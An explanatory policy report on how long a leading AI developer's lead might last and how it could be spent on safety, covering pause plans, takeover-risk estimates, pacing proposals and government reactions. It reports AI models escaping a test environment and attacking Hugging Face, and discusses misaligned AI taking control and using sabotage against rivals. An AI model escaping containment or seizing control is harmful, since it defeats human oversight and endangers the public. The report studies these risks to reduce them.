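For an American competitor, the most important assumption is the length of the takeoff. It is typically two or three months behind the leader and has similar compute, so it would probably automate its research soon after the leader does, and its lag could then stay about the same. In a takeoff like Gan's, a competitor that followed the leader's path two months later would be at only 60 on the scale when the leader reached 100. In a takeoff of five or ten years, the same lag would usually mean a much smaller difference.

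Whether American companies keep selling their best models matters more for a Chinese developer. If they do, the developer can use those models in its research and train its own models on their outputs, so its lag may shrink to weeks as everyone speeds up. If they keep their best models for internal use, the developer has to automate research with its own weaker AI and fewer chips. The lead could then last longer than today's four to eight months, unless the developer steals the leader's model or the leader's progress stalls.

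But holding back a model helps only until a competitor sells a similar one. A long lead over China therefore requires either that all the leading American companies hold back their best models, or that one of them gets so far ahead that no other company has a comparable model to sell.

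## What a developer could do with weeks, months or years

Most proposals for how to use a lead are about safety. *Misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment in very capable systems. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI might take control away from people altogether. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted the possible responses by how much time they would provide.

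| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team, perhaps ten people, works inside a company that does not slow down | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgments. The plans differ in effort and cooperation as well as time, so the figures do not isolate the effect of extra months.

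### Weeks

In a few weeks, a leader can test its new model, warn governments and start fixing software the model could attack. Anthropic had six weeks with Mythos Preview before announcing it.

A developer can issue a warning quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

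Acting on a warning is slower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The tests would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish them in time.

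A lead of weeks is too short for new laws. Congress passed an act on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later a reportable "critical" incident still has no settled definition.

A lead of a few weeks would be only partly enough for patching software, because people take time to install fixes and attackers can learn from published ones, as the Firefox tests with GLM-5.3 showed. It would help most with software that updates itself, such as browsers, and least with hospital or factory equipment that somebody has to update by hand.

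### Two to nine months

In Plan C, a company stops or slows down while it is still ahead and uses the time for safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen described how to do this in an alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. They assume a responsible company whose nearest rival, American or foreign, would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They call the roadmap a very rough draft.

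They advise the company to keep advancing its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research. The company should then stop raising the AI's general capability and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. Once the company is satisfied, it should hand the AI the work of building the next generation.

The argument for stopping late is that better AI does more safety research per month. It also lets researchers study systems closer to the ones that worry them. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AI makes the labour in AI research *x* times as fast, it speeds up safety research by less:

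speed-up of safety research = *x*^0.6

He expects a smaller gain for safety because researchers understand the field less well and find its results harder to check. The table shows the formula's results for different stopping points.

| Speed-up of AI research labour when the company stops | Safety research done in each month of the pause |
|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9 months' worth |
| 5× | 2.6 months' worth |
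| 15× | 5.1 months' worth |
| 100× | 16 months' worth |

Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up at the recommended stopping point is 5× to 100×. The last row is probably too high, because Greenblatt used the formula only for speed-ups of up to about 15× and expects safety research to fall further behind at higher speed-ups.

People could also slow the work. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the main limit at about the level of AI capability where they would stop. Smarter AI would produce results faster than people could check them, which is one reason not to go further.

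Stopping late makes sense only if the AI is much less dangerous before the stopping point than after it. In Gan's main case, it is better to stop earlier, at the very start of the takeoff, but that case assumes that better AI does not speed up safety research. Waiting can also shorten the time rivals need to catch up by about two months in that model.

Greenblatt and Larsen would have a company stop earlier in some cases, such as when its lead is large enough that it can stop without falling behind. A company with poor security may also lose little of its lead by slowing down, because a rival that advances mostly by stealing the leader's work will slow down too.

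The company should keep some of its lead for after the handover, because its AI will still have to build more capable successors and make them trustworthy, with rivals close behind. If no lead is left, the AI will have to rush this work or let a less careful developer get ahead.

### A budget for six months

Suppose a leader could pause for six months before its nearest rival caught up. The split below is invented but follows the roadmap's order.

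| Use | Months |
|---|---|
| Test the model, decide to stop, and move staff and chips to safety research | 0.5 |
| Do safety research with the AI's help | 3.5 |
| Check the results and decide whether to hand over | 0.5 |
| Keep in reserve for the period after the handover | 1.5 |

Warnings and patches do not need a separate line, because other people can work on them during the pause. In its 3.5 months, the company can do about 18 months' worth of safety research if it stops when AI research labour is 15 times as fast, or about seven months' worth if it stops when that labour is three times as fast.

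The other three items would take 2.5 months however long the lead was, or at least would not shrink in proportion to it. A two-month lead, which is typical between American rivals, would be too short for them even if the company did no safety research. Doubling the lead from six months to 12 would increase the time left for research from 3.5 months to 9.5, or 2.7 times.

The company would also have to guess the length of its lead, because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. If it thought it had six months but really had four, it would lose the whole reserve and half a month of research.

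Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of even a well-run Plan C, because a few months is too little time to be very sure the AI is trustworthy. This is more pessimistic than Greenblatt was in 2025, when he put the risk at 45% under Plan D, which should be riskier than Plan C. The two still recommend Plan C to a company with no better choice, and expect real companies to do something less sensible.

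Some projects would clearly take too long. One is copying human brains into computers, so that people could work as fast as AI and would not have to trust it. The roadmap guesses, with low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous funding.

### One to three years

A company with an American competitor two months behind cannot gain a year by itself. The US government might be able to gain one by holding back every American developer at once and slowing foreign ones. According to Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Amodei has argued that slower capability gains could provide a year or two for safety research and testing.

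That paper adds a condition, which is that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection. Gan's later model gives an idea of the difference. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader stops for 12 months and uses the spare compute to serve customers, it falls only to 71%. If the compute goes to safety research, it falls to 29%. (These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes its takeoff.)

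A year or more would also give governments time to train inspectors, test ways of monitoring chips and negotiate with China. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks and more leverage in negotiations. It also recommends making society better able to withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI, which would be useful whoever was ahead.

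A three-year pause is hard to reach this way. In Gan's main case, a leader that stopped alone could pause for only about 15 months, even if the government halved what the follower learns from the leader. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 29% to 18%. Reaching the upper half of Plan B's range would require a follower much weaker than the one in the model, or one that had also agreed to stop.

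### About ten years

Plan A depends on such an agreement. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's aim as replacing a breakneck race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

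The two governments would let chip companies sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Developers would also have to publish their training methods and safety techniques.

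A leader under Plan A would therefore give up much of its lead instead of using it. In return, researchers would have years to study each generation of AI before building the next. The plan has large drawbacks, since people would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI and inspections could expose military or commercial secrets.

Controlling chips might not be enough. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such research. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had enough support. Another commenter thought the danger was smaller, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. Experiments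 by Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this argument.

The agreement also has to last, and inspection costs more as growing compute shortens the time available to catch a cheat. In Gan's model, each government accepts that cost only while it is smaller than the gain from cooperating. With Gan's chosen values, the cost catches up with the gain after about 19 months, whereas the pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement stays worthwhile for 25 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to almost 32 months, close to the end of Gan's three-year pause. These figures depend on values that nobody has measured, but they suggest that making inspection cheap may matter as much as getting the agreement signed.

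The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. It gives the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, according to Timewell (2026), and considers Plan D the most likely path.

Ten years may still be too short. Some commenters would rather delay superintelligence for more than 25 years and use the time to raise human intelligence. Kokotajlo thinks the whole population would need far longer than that to adopt the technology for raising intelligence. Sceptics of shorter pauses doubt that even several years of serious effort would make AI safe. The people making these plans have only their own guesses about how much each extra year would raise the chance of success, which is the central unknown.

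### What remains after a rival catches up

The developer's lead eventually ends. Some uses of it are complete by then and keep their value, while others work only while the rival is behind.

| Use of the lead | The day after a rival catches up |
|---|---|
| Patches that people have installed | They still protect against the same flaws, though a stronger model may find new ones |
| Warnings to governments | Officials still have the information and any plans they made with it |
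| A safety method given to rivals | It protects everyone who uses it |
| A safety method kept secret | It makes only the leader's models safer |
| A signed agreement with working inspections | It may last if both sides still gain from it |
| Bargaining power from being ahead | It is gone, apart from any concessions already won |
| A military or hacking advantage | It is gone, unless the leader used it to change something lasting |

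Anthropic's case for an American lead belongs partly in the second group. Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. Those rules might outlast the lead if other countries had already adopted them, but a rival with equally good AI would have less reason to accept new ones.

A pause for safety research can belong to either group, and Gan's figures show how much this matters. In Gan's model, the leader stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and moves the compute to safety. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe, which means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control caused by either country's AI.

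| What happens after the first country finishes its takeoff | Both race | Leader pauses for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The danger from both countries ends | 80% | 29% |
| The follower carries on with its own weaker safety research | 99% | 94% |
| The follower carries on, with safety research as productive as the leader's | 94% | 62% |
| The follower carries on and also adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

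By Gan's equations, each month of the pause cuts the danger of the leader's later models by about 17%, and 12 months cut it by almost 90%. The leader loses part of this gain after it restarts, because by then it has more compute and less time to learn during the rest of the takeoff. Even so, the chance that its own AI causes the first catastrophe is 19% instead of 67%.

None of this makes the follower's AI safer. If the follower goes through the same dangerous stages a little later with weaker safety research, the world has mostly postponed the catastrophe, and the year's work reduces the risk by only five percentage points. Sharing half of the results would reduce it by another 47 points. Sharing without pausing would achieve much less, because a leader that races has few results to share.

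The percentages are inputs and outputs of a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader racing at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that figure is 25%, the risk of catastrophe in a race between the two countries is 28%. The leader in the table also uses its entire window and restarts just as the follower catches up. A company that followed the six-month budget would keep some time in reserve and get less research done.

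Rivals may not adopt a safety method even if the leader offers it for free. Greenblatt and Larsen expect them to use it if it has little effect on their AI's speed or expense, but a rival that is racing would probably refuse one that made its AI slower or much more expensive. The leader may also hesitate to share its methods, because some work that makes an AI more reliable also makes it more capable, and sharing that work could shorten the lead.

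The leader could go further and let its rivals overtake it. It would permanently stop developing more capable AI, put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever finished first. Sacrificing its lead would also send governments a credible warning. Greenblatt and Larsen think this could plausibly be the right choice, but that a company's leaders are very unlikely to make it. They also worry that the winner would apply the safety methods badly, though they acknowledge that this is a convenient belief for a leading company.

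### Stopping rivals by force or sabotage

The 29% figure depends on the danger ending for both countries when the first one finishes. Gan suggests a defensive intervention by the winner as one way this might happen, and treats it as an assumption. A leader that could not persuade its rivals to adopt its safety methods might try to stay ahead of them permanently, ask governments to ban their projects, or stop them itself.

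Greenblatt and Larsen briefly discuss sabotage and military advantage as ways a lead could end. The argument for using them is that a careful leader gains little if a careless rival builds misaligned superintelligence a few months later. If its AI gave it a large enough advantage, the leader might be able to stop the rival without a long war.

The most immediate objection to attacking another state's AI projects is that it could start a war, possibly between nuclear powers. A rival that expected an attack would also have reason to strike first or hide its work, and either would make an agreement harder to reach. The plan could therefore shorten the leader's window before the leader had a chance to use it.

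A company that disabled its competitors would also take power over everyone else without anybody's consent. Greenblatt and Larsen describe one version of this option as the company taking over the world. Even a government acting lawfully at home might use safety as an excuse to protect a favoured company.

The leader would need to rely on its AI for much of this before it knew whether the AI was trustworthy. If the AI was misaligned, giving it weapons or access to other countries' computer systems would make it easier for the AI to take over. A rival that kept its researchers could also rebuild its data centres after a successful attack, so the leader would have to keep attacking for as long as the danger lasted.

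## Whether a leader could and would use its window

Spending the lead means slowing or stopping capability work while still ahead, usually to do safety research. The plan works only if several things are true at once:

- the leader knows that it is ahead
- it knows roughly by how much
- it recognises the moment to slow down
- its directors, investors and government accept the cost
- its rivals do not speed up in response

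If each of the five independently had a 70% chance of being true, there would be only a 17% chance that all were true. In practice they are connected. For example, a government that made every American company slow down would both spread the burden and hold back the leader's nearest rivals.

### Estimating the lead

A leader can test its rivals' released models but not their unreleased ones. OpenAI held o3 back for nearly four months, so a leader that judged its rivals by their released models could easily overestimate its lead by three months.

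The six-month budget described earlier allows three and a half months for safety research, after half a month of preparation. If the leader's real lead is three months rather than six, the rival catches up after only two and a half months of that research. The leader must then either hand AI development to a system it has not checked or let the rival pass. With the same three-month error, a leader on a 12-month plan would have done eight and a half months of research before the rival caught up. A company that made this error and thought it was two months ahead of an American competitor would be a month behind, and pausing would put it further back.

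Underestimating the lead would also cut research short. A leader that had six months but planned for three would leave only half a month for research, because preparation, checking and the reserve take two and a half months.

Outside auditors could reduce the error. The AI Futures Project wants them to see evaluations of companies' internal models. This would at least let the government know which American company was ahead. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies collect and analyse more information about AI development abroad.

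### Recognising the moment

The AI Futures Project favors aggressively slowing companies once those companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether the slowdown should start now. They warn that by the time people agree AI has reached this milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

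In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, but warned against adopting stricter measures before the evidence supported them. By September he thought companies had to slow down. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Epoch AI's public benchmarks showed no such speed-up as of August. A company may see a speed-up in its internal models before outsiders can, but it then has to persuade outsiders with evidence they cannot check.

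### What the companies have offered

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

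Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting the letter, according to Fist and Khan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies want the option of slowing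 down together, but it is no evidence that any company would slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12. Besides the faster progress, he cited the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

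1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He therefore proposed that everyone slow down together, and did not offer to give up Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

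In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale is a public example, but Anthropic could keep using the model for its own work.

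Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of the September essay. Grech (2026), writing five days after the essay in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Altman promised to give evaluators the same access and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that neither had defended the idea since President Trump attacked it. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous.

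### Investors and the government

Investors may be harder to persuade than chief executives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. But people who invested because of that forecast would have reason to object to a long slowdown. Competitors also have reason to be suspicious of slowing everyone equally, because it would tend to keep Anthropic in front.

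The US government has so far rejected the idea. Trump said on September 13 that he opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and whoever won in AI would win overall. The next day he called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

The White House accord that the companies signed on September 29 is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might reveal a reason to slow down, but the companies would still decide whether to do so.

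The same government had already held back particular models. According to Fortune (2026), export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both models offline for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials can therefore act quickly when they see a security risk, but delaying a release does not stop a company from improving its models internally.

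### One company or all of them

The time available depends on the nearest rival that keeps going, so it grows as more companies and countries slow down together. The table combines the lags reported earlier with the AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Who slows down | Nearest rival still racing | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company, typically two to three months behind | Two to three months, or only weeks if the rival has a better unreleased model |
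| Every American company | A Chinese developer, four to eight months behind | Up to about a year |
| The United States and China | Anyone outside the agreement | Years, possibly decades |

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Antitrust law is a likely obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

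The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would avoid that problem by having the government impose the slowdown.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | They could prepare training data for later, and staff could still make existing models cheaper to run |
| Compute minimums | Use, for example, at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at lower capability levels, where it is less valuable |
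| Older models for research | Use only AI that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk estimated by outside assessors below a set level | Companies or officials could put pressure on the assessors |

The group would start with the simplest option, then choose either compute minimums or older models, and move to a risk limit once competent assessors existed. Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the results with its competitors.

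Investors would find the compute minimums easier to accept than an idle data centre, because serving customers would bring in revenue. But the company whose 2026 accounts Gan cited spent at most 27% of its compute spending on serving paying customers, so that share would have to rise at least 2.6-fold to reach 70%.

The group gives an example risk limit of about 1% a month for each of three companies. It estimates that this limit could reduce the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% at full speed to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If the companies' risks were independent and exactly 1% a month each, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months, so a slowed takeoff that lasted much longer would need a stricter limit.

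The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require a slowdown with little preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no existing law clearly allows this, and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the executive branch had already restricted AI models that year without a specific law. The second commenter is right that a crisis can speed up government action, but a leader's window could close before the crisis came.

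A company's promise to give evaluators access also doesn't guarantee that they will keep it. As another commenter noted, a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then withdraw access when an audit would restrict its training. The law gives bank examiners access, so they don't have this problem.

The Institute for Progress takes a more conditional position. It finds good evidence that AI is automating more of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous the automation would be. It proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks and at what threshold. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute towards safety research, protecting society from AI's harms, or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

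Under pacing, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

For now, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. It wants near-term policies to be useful even if the risks are small, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. It warns that without preparation, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. The AI Futures Project's approach would give more protection than the institute's if the danger arrives before anyone has agreed on the thresholds, but would sacrifice more if the danger is exaggerated.

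### The objection about China

Trump's objection that China wins if the United States slows down is also the most common one. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written for Astral Codex Ten before GPT-6 came out, Scott Alexander estimated the effect of safety rules. The rules he considered would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

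Alexander put the cost of testing at about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total to around 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce an American compute advantage of 10 times to about 9.8 times. By the earlier lag formula, with *r* = 10 and *g* = 5, that shortens the lead by about two days.

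Alexander considers the possibility that there will be ten safety rules and that each will add 10% to training costs, ten times his estimate. Together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and shorten the lead by about three months, a serious loss from a lead of four to eight months. He replies that chip policy matters far more. He cites projections that smuggling could reduce America's advantage in newly added compute from 31 times to 10 times, and that large legal chip sales could reduce it to about two times. He also argues that some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead, because they push companies to protect their model weights from spies.

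Measuring cost in money leaves out some of the effect of delay. A rule that held every new model for a month before release would shorten the public lead by up to a month, however cheap the tests were. The estimate also covers only disclosure and testing, not a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums would leave only 5% of compute for capability research, which in Gan's model more than halves the shortest catch-up time during the takeoff. Alexander accepts that concern about China would be relevant to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

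The AI Futures Project replies that China might slow down too, and that if it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. Speeding up in time requires the government to know how far behind China is, and a three-month error could leave it too little time to react. mtslive suggests that American companies could instead delay the public release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That might preserve their lead over China, but it would give safety researchers less time to catch up than slowing the internal work would.

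China's first reaction was discouraging. Its commerce ministry rejected Amodei's September essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping their lead, so by accepting his plan, China would have agreed to stay behind. The two governments have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

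If the Chinese government saw American companies slow down, it could also decide to speed up, for instance by pooling its developers' chips. By the earlier calculation, pooling could halve the time those developers need to catch up.
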